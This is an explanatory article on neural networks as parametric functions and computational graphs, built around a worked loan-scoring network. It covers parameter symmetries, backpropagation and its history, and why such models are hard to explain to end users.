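# Neural Networks as Parametric Functions and Computational Graphs, and Why End Users Find Them Hard to Explain

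## What a network computes, who uses it, and what counts as an explanation

A neural network is a computer program that turns numbers into other numbers through a long series of multiplications and additions, with one simple extra operation in between. Engineers can describe it exactly, either as a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a list of adjustable numbers, or as a graph, a diagram that shows every arithmetic step and which step feeds which. AI systems, including neural networks, now play a part in decisions about people. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn et al., 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives medical diagnoses, loan applications and jail sentences as examples. It attributes the demand for explanations partly to laws and partly to the wish for systems people can trust.

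Suppose a bank scores a loan application with a neural network, refuses the loan because the score is too low, and the applicant asks why. An engineer could answer with a printout of every number in the network and every multiplication and addition that produced the score. The printout would be complete, and anyone with a calculator and enough time could check it. But the applicant would not learn from it whether the income was too low or the debts too high, or what to change before applying again. A similar dispute arose in Austria, where a mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The case went up to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), merely passing on an algorithm does not explain such a decision intelligibly enough.

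### From an application form to a score

A network accepts only numbers, so the form has to become a list of them. Income and age are already numbers. A yes-or-no answer becomes 1 or 0, and a question with several possible answers becomes several values, each 1 or 0. About a third of New Zealand's primary care practices estimate patients' risk of heart disease and stroke with PREDICT, a statistical model (not a neural network) that treats smoking this way. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) describes one value for former smokers and another for current smokers, so someone who has never smoked has a 0 for both. A photograph becomes the brightness values of its pixels. For text, software cuts it into short pieces and looks up a list of numbers for each piece.

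The list then goes to a row of small calculating units, called nodes or "neurons". Each node multiplies every incoming number by a weight, then adds up the products and one further number, its bias. A weight sets how strongly and in which direction an input affects the total, and the bias shifts the total up or down regardless of the inputs. The node then applies a fixed operation to the total, usually one that a weighted sum could not reproduce. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) defines a typical neuron this way. A common choice for the operation is ReLU ("rectified linear unit"), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the node's activation for that input.

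Suppose a node has weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −3. If its inputs are 4 and 1, the total is 8 − 1 − 3 = 4, and ReLU leaves it at 4. If the inputs are 1 and 2, the total is 2 − 2 − 3 = −3, and ReLU turns it into 0. The node then contributes nothing to the rest of the calculation, and raising the first input from 1 to 1.1 would not change that. Without a nonlinear function such as ReLU, any chain of nodes would reduce to a single weighted sum plus a bias.

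Nodes that work side by side on the same inputs form a layer, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) describes a network's size by listing the sizes of its layers, so a 10-20-5 network takes in ten numbers, has one layer of twenty nodes, and returns five numbers. It has 325 adjustable numbers, called parameters, counting one weight for every connection and one bias for every node after the inputs. The loan network, an invented example small enough to work through by hand, is a 2-2-1 network. It takes in two facts about an applicant, processes them with two ReLU nodes, and returns one score. Each ReLU node has two weights and a bias, and so does the last step that produces the score, which makes nine parameters. Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith (2023) already mentioned networks with trillions of parameters in *Language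 Models*, a guide for lay readers.

Serrano and colleagues compare a parameter to a knob on a machine. Their simplest machine is a spam filter that counts the rude words in an email and sends the email to the spam folder if the count is above a threshold, which is the filter's only knob. If the threshold is too high, nothing gets filtered, and if it is too low, good mail goes to spam too. A person can set this knob by thinking about it and trying a few values. For a network, people choose only the architecture, which is how many knobs there are and how they work together, and an automatic procedure called training sets the knobs.

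Training needs examples with known answers, such as old loans with records of whether each was repaid. It also needs a loss function, a formula that measures how far the network's outputs are from those answers. The training procedure calculates which small change to each parameter would reduce the loss, makes those changes, and repeats. Serrano and colleagues compare this to a hiker looking for the deepest valley in the mountains on a dark night. The hiker feels with one foot for the steepest way down, takes a small step, and repeats this until the ground seems flat. Training uses calculus to find the way down, by computing the gradient, which is how fast a result changes when one of the numbers behind it changes slightly.

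So no engineer picked any of the weights for a reason, and there are no design notes to explain them. In an ordinary program, a programmer might write a line that refuses any applicant whose debts exceed half a year's income, and could later point to that line. A trained network may behave almost as if it had such a rule, but the rule isn't written anywhere in it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, write that neural networks "aren't built; they're grown." The inputs and output of the loan network have names that everyone understands, but the two nodes between them have none. According to *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, the variables inside a network typically lack any interpretation.

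### Developers, end users and the people affected

What counts as an explanation depends partly on who is asking. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (Ras, van Gerven and Haselager, 2018) distinguishes six roles around a network and illustrates them with a self-driving car. At the bank, an engineer works out what type of network suits the task, and a developer builds the network into scoring software. The bank is the software's owner, and the loan officer who works with its scores is the end user. The applicant is the data subject, the person whose data the software processes and who is affected by the outcome. A banking supervisor or a consumer group would be a stakeholder. NIST's *Appendix A*, a list of roles around AI systems, also separates the people who use a system from the "affected individuals" and communities, though its end users range from AI experts to first-time users of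 technology.

The loan officer sees hundreds of scores and the applicant sees one, or perhaps only the refusal letter, but neither can read the network, which is what matters for explanation. In the broad sense, then, an end user is anyone without training in machine learning who uses a system or bears the consequences of its output. Ras and colleagues observe that experts and lay people want to know different things. Engineers and developers mostly want to know whether the system works as intended, so that they can repair or improve it. Lay people want to know how a particular outcome came about, often because they suspect that something in it is unfair.

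### Audience, language, purpose

Merry and colleagues' *Explanation Beyond Intuition* accounts for these differences by defining an explanation as a representation of a model in some language, for some audience and purpose. A model is explainable if it has a representation that is accurate to the model, uses a language the audience understands, and meets the purpose. An account that fails any of these conditions is not useful to an end user as an explanation, though it may be true and well written.

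Merry, Riddle and Warren had defined these terms earlier, in *A mental models approach for defining explainable artificial intelligence* (2021). They use "language" very broadly, to include charts, formulas and physical objects. The audience is the group of people who will receive the explanation. An explanation is accurate if someone could reproduce the model's results from it, possibly with some extra work.

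In their medical example, a man learns from his doctor that he is at high risk of cardiovascular disease, and he wants to know why. The risk score comes from a regression, a formula that multiplies each risk factor by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. Many researchers regard regressions as models that need no further explanation. The doctor could show him the formula, and no account could be more accurate, since the formula is the model. It would satisfy a statistician who wanted to know which factors go with higher risk. But the patient wants to understand what is happening to his health so that he can change how he lives, and he may not know what a coefficient is or what some of the factors mean. The formula alone doesn't explain his risk to him, though the doctor's translation of it can.

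New Zealand's handbook for primary care translates a risk model of this type into coloured grids. Doctor and patient look up age, sex, smoking, diabetes, blood pressure and cholesterol, and find a band such as 2.5 to 5% risk. The grids are coarser than the formula, but they are accurate to the width of a band. Merry and colleagues count them as an explanation for both doctors and patients. They leave it to future studies to determine whether patients understand the grids, or live healthier lives because of them.

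The patient's lack of training is only part of the problem, because a statistician can't follow a regression with 10,000 terms either. It is true that all 10,000 contributions add up to the score, but Merry and colleagues point out that this only repeats that the model is linear. Making a calculation bigger can make an accurate account of it too hard to follow, even for people with the right training.

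The definition also has an internal tension. Read literally, its requirement that someone could reproduce the model's results would rule out nearly every short answer to a loan applicant, such as "Your debts were too high." Merry and colleagues relax the requirement by allowing an explanation to be less precise than the model. Phillips and colleagues similarly let the required accuracy vary with the level of detail. They list "meaningful" and "explanation accuracy" as separate principles and note that more of one can mean less of the other. Neither group specifies how much an explainer may leave out before a simple account becomes false.

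An explanation is accurate here if it correctly describes how the model reached its output, even if that output is wrong. Suppose the bank's network gives low scores to everybody from one postcode, although people there repay their loans as reliably as anyone else. "Your postcode lowered your score" is then an accurate explanation, and an applicant can understand the refusal without accepting it.

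Some philosophers would not tie explanation to an audience. *What is Interpretability?* considers four established accounts of scientific explanation, ranging from deduction from general laws to the description of a mechanism, and argues that under all four, a phenomenon does not become less explainable as it becomes more complex. On that view, the engineer's printout might well be an explanation, and what the applicant lacks would be called interpretability. This is a useful warning against concluding that nobody can explain a network because one person cannot follow it. But changing the term does not help the applicant. Defining explanation by audience, language and purpose has the practical advantage that we can test whether an account qualifies by asking the people who received it.

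### One refusal, or every possible one

The applicant asks about one score. Researchers call an explanation of a single output local, and an explanation of how the model behaves on all possible inputs global. Merry and colleagues note that a global explanation is harder to produce, since anyone who can explain every prediction can explain any one of them. Lay people mostly ask for local explanations, but these can miss what worries them. An applicant who suspects that the bank's network lowers immigrants' scores needs to know how it scores other people, which an explanation of one score doesn't show. Ras and colleagues include the suspicion of unfair outcomes among the concerns that are hard to address with explanation methods.

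Another difference is where the explanation comes from. A small decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions, and an applicant can follow his own path through it, for example from income below one amount, to debts above another, to refusal. The path is part of the model, so no separate explanation is needed. Ras and colleagues write that inspecting a deep network's calculation does not yield such an explanation, because there are too many parameters and nobody can foresee their combined effect. Researchers therefore usually try to explain the network after training. They commonly build a second, simpler model that imitates the network, sometimes only for cases close to the one in question, and explain that model instead. Joyce, Kormilitzin and colleagues (2023) write in *Explainable artificial intelligence for mental health through transparency and interpretability for understandability*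 that much of the field has come to mean roughly this by "explainability".

An imitation of a model can differ from it exactly where it matters. In their 2021 article, Merry and colleagues think that an imitation may be enough for someone looking for hypotheses to test by other means, but that a regulator who wants proof that a model does not discriminate may insist on an explanation of the model itself.

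The engineer's printout is the model itself, with nothing left out, yet it still leaves the user without an answer. Researchers have a similar problem. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare them to a physicist who knows every particle and force and can move single atoms at will. Researchers know every weight, can compute the output for any input, and can change any value in mid-calculation, yet they do not understand the system. Ayonrinde and Jaburi explain this partly with a scheme by the vision scientist David Marr, which separates the goal of a computation, the procedure that reaches it, and the implementation, the machinery that carries the procedure out. Engineers know practically everything about a network's implementation, but a "why" question usually concerns the goal or the procedure, neither of which the printout contains.

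Researchers are trying to fill this gap with something shorter than the printout. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) aims for short descriptions of the computation a network carries out on a given input, but concedes that the field has no principled general measure of what makes a part of a network simple. Such a description would be written for researchers, in their terms, so a loan applicant would still need someone to translate it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they want to explain networks as scientific objects and that uses such as medical diagnosis are secondary for them.

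## The network as a function with adjustable numbers

A parametric function is a formula containing adjustable numbers, called parameters, that must be set before it can give an output. A simple example is the straight line, f(x; a, b) = a·x + b. With a = 2 and b = 1, it turns 3 into 7. With a = −1 and b = 0, it turns 3 into −3. The formula always multiplies the input by one number and adds another, and the parameters determine which of infinitely many lines it describes. The general notation is f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ (theta) stands for all the parameters. For a neural network, θ contains every weight and bias.

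### The formula, layer by layer

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, define a network with k layers by one equation, which the software applies k times:

h(i) = f(i)( h(i−1) W(i) + b(i) ), for i = 1, …, k

Here h(i) is the list of activations in layer i, h(0) is the input x, and h(k) is the output. W(i) is a matrix, a table of weights with one row for each number that enters the layer and one column for each node in it. Multiplying h(i−1) by W(i) gives the weighted sum for each node. The list b(i) holds the biases, one per node. The activation function f(i) is the fixed operation that turns each node's weighted sum plus bias into its activation, and is one step in the function f, which represents the whole network.

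Barceló and colleagues use ReLU in every layer except the last, where they use a step function that returns 1 if the total is zero or more and 0 if it is negative. Developers usually train such a network with a smooth curve called the sigmoid in the last layer, but after training, a yes-or-no decision depends only on the total that goes into the curve. The inputs in the article are all zeros and ones, but the equation works just as well for amounts of money.

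The loan network has k = 2. Its inputs are an applicant's income x1 and debt x2, both in units of $10,000, and it computes

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x2 − 2)

s = h1 − 2·h2 − 1

The bank approves the loan if the score s is zero or more. In the notation of the general equation, h1 and h2 are the two entries of h(1). The matrix W(1) has the row (1, 0) for income and the row (−1, 1) for debt, and b(1) is (0, −2). W(2) is a single column with the entries 1 and −2, and b(2) is −1. The nine parameters, listed node by node with each node's bias last, are θ = (1, −1, 0, 0, 1, −2, 1, −2, −1).

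The refused applicant has an income of $40,000 and debts of $30,000, so x = (4, 3). The weighted sums in the first layer are 4 − 3 = 1 and 3. Adding the biases 0 and −2 gives 1 in both cases, which ReLU leaves unchanged, so h1 = h2 = 1. The score is 1 − 2 − 1 = −2, so the bank refuses the loan. An applicant with the same income and debts of $20,000 would have h1 = 2, h2 = 0 and a score of 1, which is enough for the loan.

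### Training changes θ and leaves the form alone

Training searches for a θ with a low loss. In their survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) write the loss as a function of θ and the examples. Training changes θ while the examples stay fixed. The bank then applies the trained network, with θ fixed, to different applicants.

The loan network can illustrate a training step, although its parameters are round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, not learned from data. Suppose the bank's records include an earlier customer with an income of 4 and debts of 3 who repaid, and the developer has set the target score for repaid loans at 1. The network gives this customer a score of −2, which is 3 below the target. If the loss squares the errors, this customer adds 9 to it. Raising the last bias from −1 to −0.9 would raise the score to −1.9 and reduce that contribution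 to 8.41. But the same change raises every customer's score by 0.1, including those of customers who never repaid, so training has to look for a compromise across all the records.

The bank's records may also not determine every parameter, so two settings of θ can fit them equally well but lead to opposite decisions about the same applicant. If nobody in the records had debts above $20,000, h2 would be 0 for every customer, and changing its weight in the score from −2 to +2 would not affect the loss. But with +2, the applicant would score 1 + 2 − 1 = 2 and get the loan. An ordinary loss function also depends on θ only through the outputs, so making the weights easier for a person to read does not in itself lower the loss.

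### What a coefficient means and a weight does not

In a linear regression with the same two inputs, the score would be s = β0 + β1·x1 + β2·x2, and each coefficient β would have a definite meaning. For example, one more unit of debt adds β2 to the score if income stays the same. This holds for every applicant, but it only describes the formula and doesn't mean that paying off debt makes someone a better borrower. Barceló and colleagues' perceptron, a network with no layer between input and output, is the same formula followed by the step function.

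The linear score s = x1 − 2·x2 also gives the applicant −2. The table compares it with the loan network for people with an income of 4.

| Debt | h1 | h2 | Loan network's score | Change from the row above | Linear score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | −2 | −3 | −2 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | −5 | −3 | −4 |
| 5 | 0 | 3 | −7 | −2 | −6 |

The linear score falls by 2 in every row, matching its coefficient. In the loan network, another $10,000 of debt lowers the score by one, three or two points, depending on how much the person already owes. Up to a debt of 2, only h1 changes. Between 2 and 4, both nodes change, and their effects of −1 and −2 add up to −3, a number that appears nowhere in θ. Above 4, debt exceeds income, so h1 stays at zero and only h2 affects the score.

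A single weight does not determine whether an input raises or lowers the score. The weight from income to h1 is 1, but a higher income can raise the score only because h1 also has a weight of 1 in the score. If that second weight were −1, a higher income would lower the score, although the weight on income would still be 1. For a person whose debts are well above their income, a small increase in income does not change the score.

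A person can read the loan network by looking at each node together with all of its weights. h1 is the income left after subtracting debts, and h2 is the debt above $20,000. The score is h1, minus twice h2, minus 1. The network is readable because its inputs have names and only one layer lies between them and the score. In a network with another layer, each node in that layer would combine h1 and h2 with a few hundred other nodes, none of which has a name.

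Mistral Large 4, a language model from the French company Mistral AI, has 1.05 trillion parameters, according to the company's documentation page *Mistral Large 4*, dated October 2026. Reading them aloud at one per second would take about 33,000 years. The model uses only some of its parameters at a time. The documentation page puts that number at 49 billion, while news.at's report, also titled *Mistral Large 4*, gives about 52 billion, citing the model's technical description. The report explains that only four of 128 specialised subnetworks, plus one shared one, work at each step. Reading just the active parameters would still take over 1,500 years. Mistral AI made the full set available for download at the end of October 2026.

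### Different numbers, same function

Besides being long, the list θ contains choices that make no difference to what the network computes, which would be a problem even for a reader patient enough to go through all of it.

One of them is the order of the nodes. If h1 and h2 trade places and take their weights and biases with them, θ becomes (0, 1, −2, 1, −1, 0, −2, 1, −1). Eight of the nine numbers have changed, but the applicant still gets 1 and 1 in the middle and −2 at the end. Every other possible applicant's score also stays the same, because the order in which numbers are added doesn't affect their sum. A layer of 16 nodes has 16! = 16 × 15 × … × 1 orderings, or about 21 trillion. A network with two such layers has the square of that number.

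The scale of a node is arbitrary too. If we multiply the weights and bias leading into h1 by 10, and h1's weight in the score by 0.1, the applicant's h1 becomes ReLU(40 − 30) = 10, which still contributes 0.1 × 10 = 1 to the score. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) derives this from the fact that ReLU(α·z) = α·ReLU(z) for every positive α. The equation fails for negative α, since ReLU(−1 · 3) is 0 but −1 · ReLU(3) is −3.

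Rescaling h1 amounts to changing its unit from $10,000 to $1,000. A regression coefficient also depends on units, and the β for debt would shrink to a tenth if the bank measured debt in thousands. The bank chose its unit and can state it, but nobody chose units for the hidden nodes. A large weight may therefore mean that a connection is important, or only that the node's values happen to be small.

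Zhao and colleagues call a change of θ that leaves the output the same for every input a functional symmetry. Turning −2 into +2 in the example with incomplete records does not qualify, because the outputs agreed only on the customers the bank had seen. Which symmetries a network has depends on its activation function. Reordering the nodes within a layer works for all activation functions, as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes, but free rescaling fails for the sigmoid and for tanh, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), a tanh network's output stays the same if the signs of everything that enters a node and everything that leaves it are flipped. *Symmetry Breaking in Neuroevolution* (2011) counts 2^N × N! equivalent settings for a tanh layer with N nodes, or about 1.4 × 10^18 for 16 nodes. A ReLU layer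 has infinitely many, because its nodes can be rescaled by any positive factor.

Language models have still more freedom of this kind. Most are transformers, whose attention steps compare pieces of text by multiplying two lists of numbers, a query and a key. Only the product affects the result. Zhao and colleagues show that in the standard design one can therefore apply any invertible matrix (one whose effect another matrix can undo) to the query weights and adjust the key weights to compensate. A reader of the loan network at least knows that h1 and h2 are separate quantities, but the entries of a query can be blended with each other without changing the network's function, so the function does not determine which quantities to examine.

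### How far a function determines its parameters

The orderings have been known since at least 1990, when Robert Hecht-Nielsen used them to reduce the work of searching for good parameters. As Zhao and colleagues recount, he identified a cone-shaped region of the space of all possible θ that contains a reordered copy of every network, so only that region has to be searched.

Héctor Sussmann (1992) and later Fefferman and Markel (1993) proved that, under certain conditions, two tanh networks that agree on every input have the same architecture and the same parameters, apart from the order of the nodes and flipped signs. This limits the argument so far, because the parameters of such a network are not arbitrary as a set. Someone who knew the function perfectly could in principle work them out, but they do not come with a meaning for each number.

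In a ReLU network, different parameters can produce the same function even when no reordering or rescaling of nodes turns one set into the other. For example, a node whose weights are all 0 and whose bias is −1 always outputs 0, and so does a node whose weights and bias are all 0. Zhao and colleagues call such cases hidden symmetries. They cite a proof by Petzka and colleagues (2020) that networks with a single hidden layer have none, provided no two nodes switch on along the same boundary. The loan network meets this condition, since h1 switches on where income exceeds debt and h2 where debt exceeds 2. Its scores therefore determine all nine parameters except for the order of the two nodes and the scale of each. For deeper networks the results are partial. Grigsby and colleagues (2023) found in experiments that hidden symmetries become rarer as layers get wider and more common as networks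 get deeper.

### Lining up separately trained networks

These symmetries cause practical problems when researchers compare or combine networks. Suppose a bank has two loan networks, the original and the copy with h1 and h2 swapped, and averages them parameter by parameter. The two networks compute the same function, but their average, (0.5, 0, −1, 0.5, 0, −1, −0.5, −0.5, −1), computes a different one. Both of its nodes are ReLU(0.5·x1 − 1), which ignores debt, and both count against the applicant. The highest possible score is −1, so the bank would refuse everybody, and people with high incomes would get the lowest scores. If the bank had first put the copy's nodes back in their original order, the average would have been the original network.

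With real networks, researchers test the whole straight line between two lists of parameters, θA and θB, rather than only the midpoint. They compute the loss at (1 − t)·θA + t·θB as t goes from 0 to 1, and if it stays low all the way, they call the two networks linearly mode connected. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) reports that the loss typically doesn't stay low for the raw parameters but often does once researchers account for the symmetries. In 2018, Garipov and colleagues and Draxler and colleagues had already found curved low-loss paths between trained networks, which need no reordering.

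In 2022 Entezari and colleagues conjectured that most pairs of separately trained networks would be linearly connected after a suitable reordering of their nodes. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) lists some support for this, including a proof for very wide networks with one hidden layer, in an idealised mathematical limit. Other researchers fixed some of each node's weights from the outset, so that no two nodes were interchangeable, and then found low-loss lines without reordering the nodes. This second result is good evidence that node order is a large part of the obstacle to linear connection, though it comes from networks with an unusual design.

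Aligning independently trained transformers takes more than reordering. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) aligns them using four nested classes of permitted changes, from plain reordering, the narrowest, to arbitrary invertible matrices, the widest. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) starts from the reordering problem in networks made of many subnetworks, such as Mistral Large 4.

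A successful alignment suggests that two training runs produced similar sets of nodes in a different order, but it doesn't show what any of the nodes do. An alignment program may match node 3 of one network to node 11 of another, but the match doesn't help a person who couldn't interpret either node. A low loss is also an average over many examples, so networks along the line from θA to θB can be about equally accurate even as the decisions for individual applicants change from approval to refusal and back.

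### What universal approximation proves

Textbooks often introduce neural networks with the universal approximation theorem. George Cybenko proved a version in 1989 for networks with one hidden layer and S-shaped activation functions. He showed that for any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs and any margin of error, a network with enough nodes and suitable parameters can approximate the function to within that margin over the whole range. Kurt Hornik showed in 1991 that the activation function need not be S-shaped, as long as it is continuous, bounded and not constant.

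ReLU is unbounded, but two ReLU nodes can together act as one bounded node. The difference ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1) is 0 for negative z, rises to 1 as z goes from 0 to 1, and stays there. This ramp meets Cybenko's conditions. With a single input, such as debt, each steep ramp adds a step up or down at a chosen amount of debt, and enough small steps can approximate any continuous curve. A smaller margin of error takes more steps, and hence more nodes.

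So for any continuous scoring rule the bank's experts devise for incomes and debts below a million dollars, there is a network that matches it to within a hundredth of a point. The theorems of Cybenko and Hornik do not give a practical number of nodes or guarantee that training will find the right parameters.

The theorems are even less useful to someone who wants to know what a given network does. An applicant who learns that the bank uses a linear score knows, before seeing any coefficients, that another $10,000 of debt lowers everyone's score by the same number of points. Learning that the bank uses a neural network rules out almost nothing, because some θ comes close to any continuous way of treating applicants, sensible or discriminatory. In the staircase network, a reader could at least go through the nodes pair by pair and look up the position and height of each step. But the theorems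 only guarantee that a suitable θ exists, and nothing in training favors the one laid out like a staircase.

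## The network as a graph of operations

A computer calculates the loan network's score one small operation at a time, and it must compute h1 and h2 before s. A computational graph is a diagram of these operations. Each operation is a node, and an arrow, called an edge, runs from one node to another if the second uses the result of the first. Input nodes hold numbers from outside the network, such as the applicant's income and debts. Computation nodes hold operations, such as a subtraction or a ReLU. The output node produces the final result, here the score.

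Following the arrows never leads back to the same node, so the operations can always be ordered so that each comes after everything it depends on. The software fills in the input nodes, works through the operations in that order and records each result. The full record of operations and values for one input is called the trace. The trace for the refused applicant, who has an income of 4 and debts of 3, has seven lines.

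| Node | Operation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | input (income) | 4 |
| x2 | input (debt) | 3 |
| z1 | x1 − x2 | 1 |
| z2 | x2 − 2 | 1 |
| h1 | ReLU(z1) | 1 |
| h2 | ReLU(z2) | 1 |
| s | h1 − 2·h2 − 1 | −2 |

Here z1 and z2 are the totals passed to the two ReLU operations. Neither depends on the other, so the computer could calculate them in either order or at the same time. In *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning*, Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015) also call such a record a Wengert list, after a 1964 article, and cite Bauer (1974) for drawing it as a graph.

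### Working backwards from the score

Engineers draw networks as graphs mainly because graphs provide an efficient way to compute the gradients used in training. The method is reverse-mode differentiation, known in machine learning as backpropagation. It works backward through the trace from the output. At each node it computes a second number, the adjoint, which is how fast the score changes when that node's value changes slightly. The adjoint of the score s is 1, because s changes exactly as fast as itself.

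For any other node, the software computes the adjoint by going through each arrow leaving the node, multiplying the adjoint at the arrow's far end by the slope of the operation there, and adding up the products. The slope of ReLU is 1 if its total is positive and 0 if it is negative. At exactly zero, ReLU has a corner and no single slope, so programmers have to pick one, usually 0.

| Node | Calculation | Adjoint |
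|---|---|---|
| s | starting value | 1 |
| h1 | 1 × 1 | ds/dh1 = 1 |
| h2 | 1 × (−2) | ds/dh2 = −2 |
| z1 | 1 × 1, since z1 is positive | ds/dz1 = 1 |
| z2 | −2 × 1, since z2 is positive | ds/dz2 = −2 |
| x1 | 1 × 1 | ds/dx1 = 1 |
| x2 | 1 × (−1) + (−2) × 1 | ds/dx2 = −3 |

Debt has two arrows leaving it, so its adjoint is the sum of two terms. Each additional $10,000 of debt lowers the score by 1 point through h1 and by 2 points through h2, which gives a total of −3. This matches the change found earlier when this applicant's debts rose from 3 to 4. This slope holds only near the applicant's own figures. Cutting the debts from 3 to 1 would raise the score by 4 points, whereas a constant slope of −3 would give 6. Some explanation methods nevertheless present such gradients to users as scores for how much each input mattered.

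The same pass also gives the slopes for the parameters. To find a weight's slope, the software multiplies the adjoint of the total that the weight contributes to by the weight's input. For example, the weight from debt to z2 has the slope −2 × 3 = −6. In the same order as θ = (1, −1, 0, 0, 1, −2, 1, −2, −1), the nine slopes are (4, 3, 1, −8, −6, −2, 1, 1, 1).

Take the earlier customer with these figures, who repaid and has a target score of 1. The squared error of 9 changes −6 times as fast as the score, so the software multiplies all nine slopes by −6. It then moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. If the size of the move is a thousandth of the slope, θ becomes

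(1.024, −0.982, 0.006, −0.048, 0.964, −2.012, 1.006, −1.994, −0.994).

The step raises the customer's score from −2 to about −1.2 and reduces the squared error from 9 to about 4.9. But it also makes h2 harder to interpret. Before the step, h2 was the debt above $20,000, and it was easy to read because its weight on income was 0. The method adjusted that weight like any other parameter because doing so reduced the error. Now h2 is ReLU(−0.048·x1 + 0.964·x2 − 2.012), which has no everyday name.

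### Why one backward pass is enough

Without reverse mode, one could estimate the slopes by running the network, nudging one parameter, running it again and comparing the two scores. Repeating this for each of nine parameters takes ten runs, including the first. In most networks, the estimates would also be slightly off, because a large nudge misses the function's curvature and a tiny one introduces rounding error. Baydin and colleagues consider the number of runs the main obstacle to using this approach in machine learning. A network the size of Mistral Large 4 would need over a trillion runs for a single training step.

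Another way is to follow every route from an input to the output, multiply the slopes along each route, and add up the products. Debt has two routes, with products of −1 and −2. This works for the loan network, but the number of routes grows exponentially with depth. A network with ten layers of 100 nodes each has 100^10, or 10^20, routes from each input to a single output, but only 90,000 connections between the ten layers.

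The backward pass uses each connection once. When it reaches h1, the adjoint of h1 already accounts for every operation between h1 and the score. This number is the same whether the slope is for income, debt or a weight, so the software computes it once and reuses it. According to *Backpropagation in the Simply Typed Lambda-calculus with Linear Negation* (2019), the forward and backward passes each take work proportional to the size of the graph, and together yield the whole gradient, however many inputs there are. The mathematician Andreas Griewank, in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?* (2012), calls this the cheap gradient principle. If a program consists only of additions and multiplications, computing its gradient takes at most about three times as many multiplications as running the program itself.

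The principle requires a single output. *Automatic differentiation in ML* (2018) notes that the running time of reverse mode grows with the number of outputs. Training meets the single-output condition because the loss is one number, even if the network returns thousands. Forward mode, which carries slopes from the inputs to the outputs, handles many outputs in one pass but needs a separate pass for each input or parameter.

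Reverse mode also needs memory. The slope of ReLU at z1 depends on whether z1 was positive, so the software must keep the values from the forward pass or recompute them. Griewank describes a compromise called checkpointing, in which the software stores some values and recalculates the rest as needed. Training therefore produces a trace for every training example, or enough of one to rebuild it, which the software uses to compute the slopes and then discards.

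### What the method leaves out

Reverse mode produces a list of numbers for one input. Symbolic differentiation, the method students learn in school, instead turns a formula into another formula that holds for every input. Baydin and colleagues say that such formulas can give insight into the structure of a problem but become unmanageably long. In one example, they start from x and apply the rule 4·x·(1 − x) three times. The result fits on one line, but its derivative, before simplification, is a sum of four products, each about as long as the original formula. Automatic differentiation, the family of methods that includes reverse mode, avoids this growth by keeping only the values. This is enough for training, which needs only the slopes at the current parameters. The formula would be more useful to a person who wanted to know how the score depends on debt in general.

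The method also ignores a program's decisions about which calculation to run. Baydin and colleagues count this as an advantage, since the same method then works for programs with loops and branches. But suppose a programmer adds a line to the bank's software that sets the score to −10 for anyone whose debts exceed half a year's income. The applicant would now get −10 because of their debts, but the gradient for debt would be 0 because −10 is a constant.

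### From rounding errors to software libraries

Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, may have been the first to describe reverse mode in general terms, though Griewank lists several people who had the idea independently. Linnainmaa told Griewank that he thought of it in a Copenhagen park in 1970. He was writing a master's thesis on rounding errors, the small inaccuracies that occur because computers store only a limited number of digits. He wanted to know how much an error at each step of a calculation would affect the final result, which is what an adjoint measures. He published some of the results in English in 1976 but did not promote them as an efficient way to compute gradients, and few people noticed them until Griewank phoned him in the late 1980s.

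Chemical engineers had used the method about five years before Linnainmaa. Griewank rediscovered it in 1987, after a colleague challenged him to find a function whose gradient could not be computed with about the same amount of computation as the function itself. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams had already popularized backpropagation for neural networks with their 1986 article. Baydin and colleagues write that for a long time researchers in neural networks and researchers in automatic differentiation were largely unaware of each other and sometimes repeated each other's discoveries.

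Software libraries such as Theano, TensorFlow and PyTorch later made computing gradients routine. A programmer writes only the forward calculation, and the library works out the backward one. Machine learning uses the graph largely because of this convenience and because the gradients take little computation. Neither reason has to do with explaining a result. The closest Griewank's history comes to explanation is a suggestion that adjoints could show which parts of a long calculation are critical and which are calm, so that engineers could simplify the calm ones.

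### How finely to draw the graph

The loan network's trace has seven lines because the table treats "x1 − x2" as one operation. Other graphs can represent the same network.

- As single multiplications and additions, it has 25 nodes. The two facts about the applicant and the nine parameters are input nodes, and there are 14 operations, including the multiplication of the income by 0 on its way to z2.
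- With one node for each unit in the usual drawing of a network, it has five: x1, x2, h1, h2 and s.
- With one node per layer, it has three, and the arrows carry lists of numbers, (4, 3) and then (1, 1).

Each of these graphs computes the same score for every applicant. Even graphs with the same level of detail can differ, since the last step could be (h1 − 2·h2) − 1 or h1 − (2·h2 + 1). A graph could also show more detail than single multiplications, down to the switching of circuits on a chip, or show the whole network as one node that takes in the applicant's form and outputs the score.

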